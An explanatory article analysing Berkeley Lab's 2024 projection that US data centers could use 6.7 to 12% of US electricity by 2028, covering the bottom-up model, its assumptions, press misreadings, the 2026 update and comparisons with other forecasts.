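# The Berkeley Lab projection that US data centers could use 12% of the country's electricity by 2028

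## What does the report project, and why was it written?

In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California manages for the US Department of Energy, published the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The report estimates that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total. It projects that they will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of the total, with servers for artificial intelligence (AI) as the main source of the expected growth.

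A data center is a building, or a room inside one, used mainly to house equipment that processes, stores and sends digital information. The estimates cover everything from server closets in small offices to the warehouse-sized sites of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They exclude cryptocurrency mining, which runs on specialized chips that do not appear in the report's shipment data. The report discusses mining in a separate chapter. The exclusion affects comparisons with totals that include mining, which the US Energy Information Administration estimated used about 70 TWh in 2023.

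### Energy, power and equipment

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy equal to one trillion watt-hours, used to measure a sector's yearly electricity use. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power equal to one billion watts, used to measure the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Servers, the computers that run programs and supply data to other computers, typically use more than half of a data center's electricity. A conventional server relies on general-purpose processors. An AI server usually adds accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Shehabi and colleagues assumed that a typical two-processor server drew 600 watts at full load in 2023, while NVIDIA rates its server with eight H100 GPUs at 10,200 watts.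 AI servers are used for training, which produces a model from large amounts of data and keeps the servers busy for long stretches, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users and so rises and falls with demand.

Storage, networking, cooling and power conversion take the rest. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Berkeley Lab estimates that the national average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023, so the overhead for each kilowatt-hour of computing fell from 0.6 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

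### The request from Congress

This was the laboratory's third such study. Congress ordered the first in December 2006, after data centers' electricity use had doubled in five years. According to the National Academies' *Context on Data Center Energy Use and Impacts* (2025), the record of a workshop where lead author Arman Shehabi spoke, the request came from concern that data centers might use a third of US energy by 2030 if the trend continued. The laboratory's 2007 report estimated that data centers used about 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of US electricity. The second report came out in June 2016.

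The Energy Act of 2020 called for the third report. It amended the U.S. Code's *Energy efficiency for data center buildings* section to give the Secretary of Energy until December 27, 2024 to publish an update of the 2016 report. The department released the update a week before the deadline. The law required projections only through fiscal year 2025, but the report extends them to 2028. The law also required a comparison of the 2016 report's estimates with new data for 2015 to 2019, and the older projection did not match the new data well.

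### The plateau, and the projection that it would last

According to the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016), electricity use by data centers grew by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% in the next five years, and by only about 4% from 2010 to 2014. Demand for computing had not slowed as much, but operators were getting far more work out of each kilowatt-hour.

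Data centers saved electricity by separating hot air from cold, or using outside air when the weather allowed, instead of blasting cold air at whole rooms. Manufacturers built servers that drew less power when idle, which mattered because most servers sat idle most of the time. Companies also put more work on fewer machines. In a news release from Berkeley Lab (2016), co-author Sarah Smith gave the example of replacing five servers, each running at about 10% of capacity, with one running at closer to 50%. The move to cloud services, where many customers share equipment in very large, well-run facilities, sped up all of these changes. The 2008 recession also helped by cutting server purchases. According to the 2016 report, data centers would have needed over 600 TWh more across the decade to 2020 if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level.

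They projected that data centers' electricity use would rise from 70 TWh in 2014 to about 73 TWh in 2020, which was reasonable given their evidence. Growth in yearly server shipments had fallen from 15% in the early 2000s to 5% and then to 3%, and they expected it to stay at 3%. Their shipment data came from the market research firm IDC in late 2014, so the figures for later years were forecasts. They assumed the maximum power of an ordinary server would stay constant, because it had barely changed since 2007, and they expected more work to shift to the largest and most efficient facilities. They closed by warning that the industry's success might prove "a plateau before an increase".

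The increase had begun within about a year. In the 2024 report, Shehabi and colleagues put data center electricity use at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 (1.9% of US electricity) and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth averaged roughly 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Their estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in the 2016 report, even though they revised the 2014 figure down from 70 TWh to 58. They lowered it partly because the older model had extended a trend in the power of the largest servers for 13 years, which gave a much higher figure than the power of any server manufacturers went on to sell.

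The report attributes the miss to the rise of AI, which the 2016 scenarios did not capture. That explanation is right for the later years. Electricity use by GPU servers rose from under 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023, and the previous decade's efficiency measures could not offset servers that drew so much power and ran so heavily. Better chips did not reduce the total either, and Shehabi said at the workshop that greater efficiency "just allows us to compute more".

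AI is a weaker explanation for the first part of the rise. Total use climbed by about 16 TWh between 2016 and 2018, when GPU servers still accounted for very little of it, and GPU shipments to US data centers stayed at around half a million a year or less through 2019. Conventional servers must have caused much of the increase. Their electricity use doubled between 2014 and 2023, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60. Total server shipments had stayed around 3 million a year for a decade but passed 6.5 million in 2022, and the full-load power of a two-processor server rose from 365 watts to 600. So two of the main assumptions made in 2016 were wrong for conventional servers as well. Shehabi told the workshop that social media and the COVID-19 pandemic were causes alongside AI.

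The 2007 report had erred in the opposite direction, with a projection that was too high. It assumed that server numbers would keep growing through 2011 as they had from 2000 to 2007, but the financial crisis then cut sales. The laboratory has twice extended a recent shipment trend shortly before it changed, which is a reason to take the width of the 2028 range seriously.

### What the 12% means

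The percentage is a share of a forecast national total for 2028, and simple division recovers that total:

580 TWh ÷ 0.12 ≈ 4,830 TWh

Dividing data centers' 2023 electricity use by their share of the national total (176 TWh ÷ 0.044) gives a national total of 4,000 TWh. The 12% figure therefore depends on national use growing by about a fifth between 2023 and 2028. If national use stayed at 4,000 TWh, the projected 580 TWh for data centers would be 14.5% of it.

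Dividing the low estimate of 325 TWh by 6.7% gives a national total of about 4,850 TWh, almost the same as the total implied by the high estimate, and rounding can explain the difference. The spread from 6.7% to 12.0% therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about data centers. Berkeley Lab's news release for the 2024 report described the range as depending on how much the rest of the economy grows, which does not fit the arithmetic. The calculation also seems to use the same national total whether data centers use 325 TWh or 580 TWh, which is a simplification because the extra 255 TWh would add to national consumption.

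The authors also expressed the range in gigawatts. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

580 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 66 GW of average draw

66 GW ÷ 0.5 ≈ 132 GW

The second step converts average draw into interconnection capacity, the most power that data centers have arranged to take from the grid. Average draw divided by this capacity is called capacity utilization, and the report assumed it was 50%. Operators reserve more power than they typically use because they need spare equipment and room for maintenance. At 50% utilization, 325 TWh a year, or an average of 37 GW, corresponds to 74 GW of capacity. The 50% figure is uncertain. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the laboratory's 2025 Update (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), kept it but noted that actual utilization is poorly documented and that the industry is trying to raise it. At 70% utilization, the same 580 TWh would need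 about 95 GW of capacity.

### The launch and the headlines

The Department of Energy published the report on December 20, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and presented it as good news. "We can meet this growth with clean energy," Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said in the announcement, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024). The announcement also listed what the department was doing about supply: on-site generation and storage, data centers on the sites of retired coal plants, new electricity rate structures, and support for advanced nuclear and geothermal power. These measures did not come from the laboratory's model. Shehabi and colleagues had estimated how much electricity data centers would use, but had not tested whether anyone could supply it.

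Reporters emphasized the top of the range. Plautz (2024), in *Data center energy demand could triple by 2028*, opened with "as much as 12 percent" of the country's electricity. RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab: Data Centers Could Need 12% of US Power by 2028* gave only the high figure in its headline but included the range in the article. Data Center Dynamics reported both 6.7% and 12%. The word "could" keeps all of these accurate, but people can easily drop it when they repeat the figure, which turns 12% into the laboratory's forecast. The 2024 report gives a range without identifying a most likely figure. The top of that range, 580 TWh, comes from setting every uncertain input to its high value at once. In June 2026, the laboratory published a central estimate for 2028 of 464 TWh.

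Coverage like this also makes it easy to mistake the 12% for AI's share. Plautz's first sentence credits the tripling to the rise of AI, which is a fair account of the growth but doesn't describe the total. In 2023 GPU servers used a little over 40 of the 176 TWh, or about a quarter, and closer to a third if their share of cooling and other overhead is included at the average PUE. Quoting 4.4% as AI's share of US electricity use therefore overstates it at least threefold. AI's share grows by 2028, but the projected total still includes conventional servers, about 22 TWh for storage and 23 TWh for networking, some of which serves AI.

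Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says*, the first news story on the findings, confused the units when it said data centers' "annual energy use" would reach between 74 and 132 gigawatts. Those are the capacity figures, and gigawatts don't measure energy used over a year. A reader who took 132 GW as a constant draw would calculate about 1,160 TWh a year, twice the top of the report's range and nearly a quarter of all US electricity. The report's wording may have contributed, since it called the 74 to 132 GW "total power demand" without separating average draw from reserved capacity. Almost six weeks after the launch, Smith (2025) warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of conference slides, that "unit conversions can be tricky" because the industry usually describes a data center by the gigawatts it could handle,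 which alone doesn't show how much electricity it uses.

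## How does the model turn chip shipments into an electricity forecast?

Shehabi and colleagues used a bottom-up model. They estimated how many servers, storage drives and network switches US data centers run, multiplied each count by the power the equipment draws, added up the results, and scaled the total up for cooling and other overhead. Many 2024 forecasts used other methods. Consultants and banks often extrapolated by applying a growth rate to an existing estimate, while utilities forecast growth from the projects developers were planning in their territory.

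Shehabi and colleagues had reasons to distrust both extrapolation and utility forecasts. Extrapolation compounds any error in the starting figure, and financial firms often kept their models private, so outsiders could not check them. Utilities can count projects that never connect, because a developer may still be choosing a supplier when a utility adds the project to its forecast. Microsoft made this complaint about Georgia Power, which had sharply raised its growth forecast. Shehabi and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Carvallo and colleagues, which found that utilities consistently overestimate both peak and average demand. Counting shipped equipment largely avoids including projects that never connect, since a manufacturer ships each server to only one place.

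A bottom-up model still needs a forecast of chips to project future electricity use. Shehabi (2025) wrote in the webinar slides *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* that forecasts of three to four years can be based on chip orders and facilities under construction, and that longer ones are "anyone's guess". The year 2028 is therefore at the edge of what the method can support. The horizon may be shorter for chips, because Shehabi and colleagues wrote in the 2025 Update that product orders cover six months to two years.

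### From shipments to installed base

The model starts with data from two market research firms, IDC and Omdia. IDC supplied the number of GPUs shipped to US data centers, along with past and forecast shipments of all servers, which it expected to reach 7.7 million a year in 2028. Omdia estimated how many AI servers hold two, four or eight GPUs, and Berkeley Lab used those estimates to convert chips into servers. It assumed that the most advanced chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 and B100, all went into eight-GPU servers, so every eight of them counted as one server.

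The Berkeley Lab team then divided the AI servers between training and inference, using IDC's estimates of what buyers wanted the chips for. Where IDC listed a chip for both, they split those chips equally. They assigned eight-GPU servers to training first and the remainder to inference. They also counted AI servers that have no accelerators, only more memory and stronger processors than usual, and assigned them all to inference.

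To get from yearly shipments to the installed base, the model adds up the shipments of the past several years. The number of years depends on how long a server stays in use:

installed base = sum of shipments over the assumed lifetime

Berkeley Lab assumed that servers lasted 4.4 years through 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years by 2023, following the practice of the largest operators. If shipments stayed constant, stretching the lifetime from 4.4 to 5.7 years would raise the number of running servers by about 30%. The lab used the same lifetimes for AI servers and did not vary them when calculating its range for 2028.

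The resulting installed base grows from 14 million servers in 2014 to 21 million in 2020 and almost 37 million in 2028. AI servers make up 1.6 million of the total in 2020 and 8 to 12 million in 2028.

### Average power per server

Multiplying these servers by their rated power, the most they could draw according to the manufacturer, would give far too high a total. Manufacturers calculate rated power by assuming that every component runs at its maximum at the same moment, so that electricians can size the wiring safely. The model instead treats an AI server as either working or idle:

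average power = operational power × operational time + idle power × idle time

Operational power is a server's typical draw while it works, and operational time is the share of the year it spends working. For AI servers, Berkeley Lab set operational power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%. It assumed that training servers work 80% of the time and inference servers 40%.

NVIDIA's server with eight H100 GPUs has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), so its operational power is 7.14 kW and its idle power 2.04 kW. The averages follow:

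Training: 7.14 × 0.80 + 2.04 × 0.20 ≈ 6.1 kW

Inference: 7.14 × 0.40 + 2.04 × 0.60 ≈ 4.1 kW

The training server uses about 54,000 kilowatt-hours a year, not counting cooling, which is roughly as much as five average US households. A million such servers would use about 54 TWh a year.

The Berkeley Lab report describes power demand for inference as half of that for training, but 4.1 kW is two-thirds of 6.1 kW. The model halves the operational time, and average power falls by less because an idle server still draws 2 kW. An inference server would have to work only 20% of the time to average half the power of a training server. The model probably used the two-thirds ratio, since the formula and the 40% figure both reappear in the 2025 Update. The difference is modest in the historical estimate. Inference accounted for nearly 60% of AI servers' electricity in 2023, so a ratio of one-half would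 have lowered that year's total by about 6 TWh before overhead.

The model uses the same formula for conventional servers, but with maximum power in place of operational power and average workload in place of operational time. By 2028, a two-processor server would draw 782 watts at full load and 27% of that when idle. At the 50% workload assumed for the largest data centers, it would average about 500 watts, a twelfth of the H100 training server's draw, so the total depends much more on the number of AI servers than on the number of conventional ones.

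### The measurements behind the 70% and the 20%

Both percentages come largely from tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one server with eight H100s. It drew 1.86 kW when idle, or 18% of its rated power, which the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* rounded up to 20%.

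The draw under load depended on how busy the GPUs were. Training a language model with 13 billion parameters kept them 93% busy, and the server's median draw was 7.92 kW. With an image classifier that processed pictures in small batches, the GPUs were only 36% busy and the median was 4.68 kW. Larger batches raised the median to 6.26 kW but finished the job in about 5 hours instead of 27, using a quarter of the electricity. When Latif and colleagues ran a stress test that loaded the GPUs, processors and memory together, the draw peaked at only 8.48 kW, or 83% of rated power.

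Measurements of a single server don't capture how power draw changes when many servers work on one model and have to wait for each other's results. Shehabi and colleagues therefore added public benchmark results from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that had trained models on up to 64 such servers at once. Across the nine training runs in the combined data, average draw per server ranged from 4.6 to 7.79 kW, or 45% to 76% of rated power.

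The report says in one passage that the servers averaged 74% of rated power, and in another gives 78%, a statistical estimate for runs that keep the hardware fully busy. It uses 70% in the forecast because some commercial work would be less demanding. A simple average of the nine runs is 65%, but the five language-model runs average 70%, so the choice looks reasonable for the kind of training that drives the forecast. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed the same nine runs in more detail and found that estimates based on rated power differ from the actual draw by 27% to 37%.

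All nine runs were training runs on one generation of chip, and the idle figure comes from one server with one cooling setup. The authors also applied the percentages to inference and to newer chips that will make up much of the installed base in 2028, although they had no measurements for either.

The operational times have weaker support. The 2025 Update says that the 80% for training and the 40% for inference came from conversations with industry experts, with "little-to-no measured data" to verify them. The 2024 report shows that industry estimates can be wrong. Industry analysts told the researchers that a typical two-processor server shipped in 2023 drew 1 kW or more at full load. The researchers checked this against two databases of server tests and data on the servers' processor core counts, and concluded that the right figure was 600 watts. They had no comparable way to check how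 much of the time AI servers are running.

### Storage, networking and cooling

The model handles storage and networking more simply. IDC reports storage shipments in terabytes, which the model converts into numbers of drives. The model then assigns each drive a fixed average power draw, about 6.4 watts for a hard disk and 11 for a flash drive in 2025. Nearly 340 million drives would use 22 TWh in 2028.

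For networking, the report counts the ports on ordinary switches and adds InfiniBand switches, which connect the servers in AI clusters, at 700 watts each. Their number is projected to grow from under 2,000 in 2020 to 1.8 million in 2028, when they use 45% of the 23 TWh for networking. The report gives only one 2028 figure each for storage and networking, although fewer GPUs would presumably require fewer InfiniBand switches.

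The last step multiplies the electricity used by all this equipment by PUE, which Berkeley Lab estimated by simulation. The lab defined 18 combinations of data center type and cooling system, from small rooms with ordinary air conditioners to AI facilities with liquid cooling. For each combination, it drew 50 sets of operating conditions, such as fan efficiency and permitted temperature, and ran them through a physical model of the cooling system with hourly data from 965 US weather stations. It then averaged the results according to where data centers are and which cooling systems they use. Average PUE falls from 1.4 in 2023 to between 1.15 and 1.35 in 2028, as more servers move to large facilities and more AI servers use liquid cooling.

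The simulations assume that every system works as designed, which the researchers say is rarely true. They give the example of rooms where one air conditioner adds moisture while another removes it. This assumption tends to make the simulated energy use too low. But many of the assumed efficiencies came from older studies, and facilities have improved since, which tends to make it too high. The researchers treated the two errors as roughly cancelling and used the middle of the simulated values for the years through 2023.

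### How the authors built the range

For 2024 to 2028, the authors varied five inputs:

| Input | Low end | High end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | IDC's 2023 forecast | IDC's 2024 forecast | Market research |
| Operational power of AI servers | 60% of rated power | 80% of rated power | Measured training runs |
| Operational time, training | 75% | 85% | Industry conversations |
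| Operational time, inference | 37.5% | 42.5% | Industry conversations |
| PUE for each type of data center | 10% below the simulated value | 10% above it | Cooling simulations |

IDC had raised its GPU forecast considerably between the two editions, as AI activity increased in 2024. The low end assumes that this surge fades and that shipments return to the growth IDC had previously forecast. Omdia's forecast implied growth between IDC's two forecasts. Other forecasts the authors reviewed were closer to IDC's older one, but they were also older.

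For the H100 training server, the operating assumptions alone give a wide spread:

Low: 6.12 × 0.75 + 2.04 × 0.25 ≈ 5.1 kW

High: 8.16 × 0.85 + 2.04 × 0.15 ≈ 7.2 kW

The high case is 1.4 times the low one, while the number of AI servers varies by a factor of about 1.5, from 8 to 12 million, so how operators run the servers matters nearly as much as how many they buy.

Most of the spread in the server's average power comes from operational power. Raising it from 70% to 80% of rated power adds about 0.8 kW to the average, while raising training time from 80% to 85% adds less than 0.3 kW. Operational power of 80% also looks hard to reach, at least for H100s, because it implies that working servers draw 8.16 kW on average, which is more than in any of the nine training runs and close to the stress test.

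Berkeley Lab gave inference time a narrower range than operational power, even though it had measured only operational power. With operational power at 70%, an inference server's average power stays close to 4.1 kW across the assumed range of 37.5% to 42.5% for inference time. If the server worked only 20% of the time, a value that the 2025 Update adopts for 2030, its average would fall to 3.1 kW, below even the 3.6 kW that results from combining the low ends of both ranges.

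The low end of the range combines the low values of all five inputs, and the high end combines all the high values. Berkeley Lab attached no probabilities to either end, so the range is not a 90% interval. All five inputs would be very unlikely to reach their high values together if they were independent. They are not fully independent, since a boom in demand for AI could raise both GPU purchases and the hours that servers work. The total could also reach 580 TWh if one input went well beyond its assumed high value while the others stayed moderate.

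### How much of the range comes from AI servers?

A rough reconstruction is possible from the report's rounded 2028 figures, although the authors did not publish this calculation. They put all servers, conventional and AI, at 240 to 380 TWh. Storage and networking add 45 TWh:

Low: (240 + 45) × 1.15 ≈ 328 TWh

High: (380 + 45) × 1.35 ≈ 574 TWh

Both results are within about 1% of the published totals. A good part of the 246 TWh gap comes from PUE rather than from how many AI servers there are or how hard they work. Raising PUE from 1.15 to 1.35 adds 85 TWh at the high server figure, about a third of the gap, and 57 TWh at the low server figure, about a quarter. This increase in PUE more than doubles the overhead for each kilowatt-hour of computing, from 0.15 to 0.35 kilowatt-hours.

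Reaching 580 TWh therefore requires both rapid AI growth and cooling efficiency at the low end of the projected range. With the high server figure and a PUE of 1.25, the midpoint of the range, the total would be about 531 TWh, or 11% of the national electricity use that the report assumes.

### What the model leaves out

IDC's accelerator data for the 2024 report covered only GPUs. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own AI chips, known as ASICs, which the model did not count as accelerators. This omission lowers the estimate. According to the 2025 Update, ASICs made up 27% of the accelerators shipped in 2024.

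The range also excludes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab estimated separately. That estimate started from the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, the efficiency of mining machines and the US share of mining. For future years, it tied miners' electricity use to the price of Bitcoin. The model does not cap data centers' total electricity use based on what power plants or the grid can supply.

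Shehabi and colleagues held the total number of servers fixed across the range. When they lowered the GPU forecast, they replaced the missing AI servers with conventional ones, so the low case has about four million more conventional servers than the high case. At up to 500 watts each, these extra servers would use as much as 17 TWh before overhead. If companies that bought fewer AI servers did not buy conventional ones instead, the low end would be somewhat below 325 TWh.

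## How have other analysts judged the projection, and how has it held up?

In June 2026 Berkeley Lab published new results from the same model, using shipment data available through late 2025. In this 2025 Update, Smith and colleagues gave a central estimate for the first time. This Reference Case is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. The 2028 figure is close to the middle of the earlier range of 325 to 580 TWh. They did not publish data centers' share of US electricity for 2028, but dividing 464 TWh by the national total implied in the 2024 report gives 9.6%.

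The researchers also estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, which is at the low end of the 2024 report's projection for that year. They lowered the 2023 figure from 176 TWh to about 168 TWh, based on their estimate of 14% growth in 2024. The main reasons are that newer data show fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, and that the researchers now think inference servers draw less power.

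Data centers' electricity use would have to grow about 25% a year from 192 TWh in 2024 to reach 464 TWh in 2028, and 32% a year to reach 580 TWh, the top of the old range. In the Reference Case, it grows 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, so 580 TWh now looks hard to reach, though still possible.

The Update is a fairly weak test of the projection because largely the same team ran the same model, and the 192 TWh for 2024 is calculated from shipments rather than from meter readings. If both versions contain the same error about how heavily servers are used, comparing them will not reveal it.

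### What changed in the inputs

The 2028 estimate stayed near the middle because several large changes offset each other.

The biggest change is that IDC now expects far fewer accelerators, with some forecasts for 2030 down by as much as half. Over the second half of 2025, however, IDC substantially raised its revenue forecast for these chips, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful and expensive units. Part of the cut in chip numbers also comes from a change in how IDC counts them. It cannot know the design of a GPU that will ship in 2029, so it counts future high-end GPUs as equivalents of NVIDIA's B300, based on how much silicon they contain. This is a sensible basis for an energy estimate because power draw rises with the amount of silicon. The cut in chip numbers therefore does not imply an equal cut in electricity use.

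The Update also adds the custom chips, or ASICs, that the 2024 report left out. It probably adds too many, because it assumes that every ASIC in IDC's worldwide count goes to a US data center. Google, for example, rents out computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. In the Update's sensitivity tests, raising ASIC shipments by 15% adds 15 TWh in 2030, which implies that all ASIC servers use roughly 100 TWh. If a quarter of them were abroad, the US total would fall by about 25 TWh, or 4%.

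Two other changes lower the estimate. The 2024 report assumed that inference servers worked 40% of the time, while the Update has them reaching only 20% by 2030. Several industry experts consulted for the Update said that operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves much of the equipment idle the rest of the day. The lower figure cuts an inference server's average power draw by about a quarter, but nobody has published measurements to confirm it. The Update also shortens the assumed lifetime of accelerated servers from 5.7 years to 5, which reduces the installed base. Some experts describe deployments that last one to three years, but other servers have run for well over five.

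In the other direction, IDC raised its forecast for all server shipments in 2028 from 7.7 million to 9.1 million. Cooling overhead is also higher. The Update has average PUE falling from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, whereas the 2024 report had it at 1.35 or below by 2028. At a 2028 PUE of about 1.39, between the Update's two figures, 464 TWh leaves about 334 TWh for computing equipment. The midpoint of the earlier range left about 355 TWh. The estimate for equipment therefore fell a little, but the total doesn't show this because the overhead is higher.

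### Which assumptions matter most?

In the Update the authors also tested the uncertain inputs separately, instead of only all together:

| Scenario for 2030 | Change from the Reference Case | Electricity use | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | None | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
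| Low Accelerator Lifetime | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All low values together | Includes lower training utilization | 521 TWh | 9.5% |
| All high values together | Includes higher training utilization and a 5.5-year lifetime | 843 TWh | 15.3% |

The High Inference Energy scenario adds 21% without a single extra server. The model's formula shows why. By 2030 the authors expect training to account for about 20% of AI servers' power and inference for 80%, so average utilization is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. With operational power at 70% of rated power, as in the 2024 report, the average draw is:

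Reference Case: 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 0.68 ≈ 36% of rated power

High Inference Energy: 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 46% of rated power

The second result is about 28% higher, which matches the reported increase in AI servers' average power. Higher idle power contributes more to this increase than higher utilization does. Idle power alone would raise the average to 43%, compared with 40% for utilization alone.

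Idle power is also one of the least certain inputs. The 20% figure comes from the Brookhaven tests, and a hardware architect at a large chip company supported it. Other experts said that operators may keep servers in a more active state to answer users quickly, which could raise idle power to 50% of rated power. With that value and no other changes, the same formula gives an average draw of 56% and a national total of roughly 900 TWh in 2030, which is above the Update's upper bound.

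The outer bounds are also not quite comparable with those of the 2024 report. The researchers no longer vary PUE or operational power, because they consider their data on both reliable.

### Why 11.8% is more than 12%

The Update projects 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, compared with the 2024 report's 580 TWh, or 12%, for 2028. The percentages are close because the Update uses a different national forecast, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. The Update's percentage implies a national total of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, while the 2024 report's implies about 4,830 TWh in 2028. Against that older total, 649 TWh would be 13.4%.

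To reach 5,500 TWh, national electricity use would have to grow by about 5% a year from 2024. Other forecasters expect much slower growth. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration forecast growth of 2% in both 2026 and 2027. *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projected nearly 2% a year through 2030, with data centers causing about half of the increase. If electricity use in the rest of the economy grew only as fast as the IEA expects, 649 TWh would be about 13.5% of the total.

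Press coverage also confused data centers' electricity use with their share of the US total. Marshall (2026) correctly reported that data centers could more than double their share of US power, but the headline was *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. In the Reference Case, their electricity use more than triples between 2024 and 2030.

### Forecasts from other methods

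The most useful outside comparison comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues based their projection on data center buildings instead of chips. They collected data for each state on data centers running, under construction and announced, then made scenarios for how many of the planned sites developers would finish. They projected that data centers would use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9% to 17% of US electricity, about 60% more than EPRI had projected in 2024. They described the new range as "roughly consistent through 2028" with Berkeley Lab's 2024 report.

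This agreement is stronger evidence than the laboratory's own revision, since estimates based on construction projects and chip shipments are likely to contain different errors. But the estimates agree less closely than they appear to. EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining and still estimates total use in 2024 at 177 to 192 TWh, no more than Berkeley Lab's figure without mining, so it must be attributing less electricity to everything else. The shares also differ. EPRI's 790 TWh is 17% of its national total, while Berkeley Lab's 782 TWh is 14.2%.

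The main lower forecast comes from the IEA. In 2025, it projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the Reference Case, although its method was broadly similar. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip and server shipments. The IEA has since mostly kept to its forecast. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which is close to the agency's earlier projection. The agency expects shortages of grid connections, advanced chips and memory to make faster growth less likely in the near term, but it sees more uncertainty after 2030.

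Berkeley Lab's forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's. In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, US data centers add about 415 TWh of annual electricity use between 2025 and 2030, while the IEA expects data centers worldwide to add 465 TWh. If both were right, the United States would account for nearly 90% of global growth. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* also projected that all US electricity use would rise by just over 420 TWh in five years, about what Berkeley Lab expects from data centers alone. At least one of the two forecasts must be far off, and which one probably depends on chip shipments in 2027 and later, beyond the period current orders cover.

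BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has by contrast raised its forecast. According to James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, the firm's July 2026 forecast for US data centers in 2035 was 194 GW, up from 106 GW seven months earlier. The December figure was already 36% above the one from April 2025, so the forecast grew about two and a half times in 15 months. The 194 GW probably refers to capacity or peak demand, because an average draw of that size would come to 1,700 TWh over a year. For that to be 20% of US electricity, the country would have to use about 8,500 TWh, twice what it uses now. A forecast for 2035 cannot confirm or refute one for 2028, but revisions of this size are a reason not to put much weight on any single forecast that far ahead.

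### Are the forecasts inflated?

Many sceptics think forecasts of data center growth are too high, and their best evidence concerns requests for grid connections. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, explains that a developer can ask several utilities for power for the same data center at little cost, then build in one place. Utilities have limited reason to question the requests, because regulators usually let them earn a return on new power plants and lines. Many of the requests behind current forecasts have no signed contract.

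The consultants then checked the total against the supply of chips. They added up the growth that regional grid operators and some utilities were forecasting, and divided it by their estimate of how much electricity each AI chip uses. To match the forecasts, US data centers would need 90% of the additional chips that the world's manufacturers could produce from 2025 to 2030. The United States accounts for less than half of global chip demand, so the consultants concluded that developers had asked for more power than they would use.

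Some people in the power industry agree. Howland (2026) reported in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said connection queues "were overstated across the country", especially in Texas, because of speculation by developers. Vistra profits when demand for electricity rises, so his remark is more persuasive than the same remark from an opponent of data centers.

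This criticism mostly does not apply to Berkeley Lab's model, which counts chips rather than requests for power. Doubts about how many chips reach the United States still apply, and the Update's assumption about ASICs is a small example. Berkeley Lab's projected US growth would also equal nearly 90% of the global growth that the IEA projects, which could mean that Berkeley Lab's projection is too high, but could equally mean that the IEA's is too low.

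The criticism also applies to the national total in the Update. The 5,500 TWh comes from a NERC forecast, which is compiled from information that utilities and grid operators supply, so inflated requests could make it too high. If so, the 649 TWh for data centers would be more than 11.8% of the true total.

One of the best-known sceptics helped write the 2024 report. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for decades, published a guide for regulators with the energy group GridLab in March 2026. In its announcement, *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, Koomey (2026) accepted that data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, up from about 2% in 2020. But Koomey warned that nobody knows how much computing people will want or how quickly its efficiency will improve, that developers may be filing duplicate requests, and that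 analysts have a long record of overestimating the energy use of information technology. Koomey advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region. The forecasting record is more mixed than that advice suggests, since the laboratory's 2016 projection was far too low.

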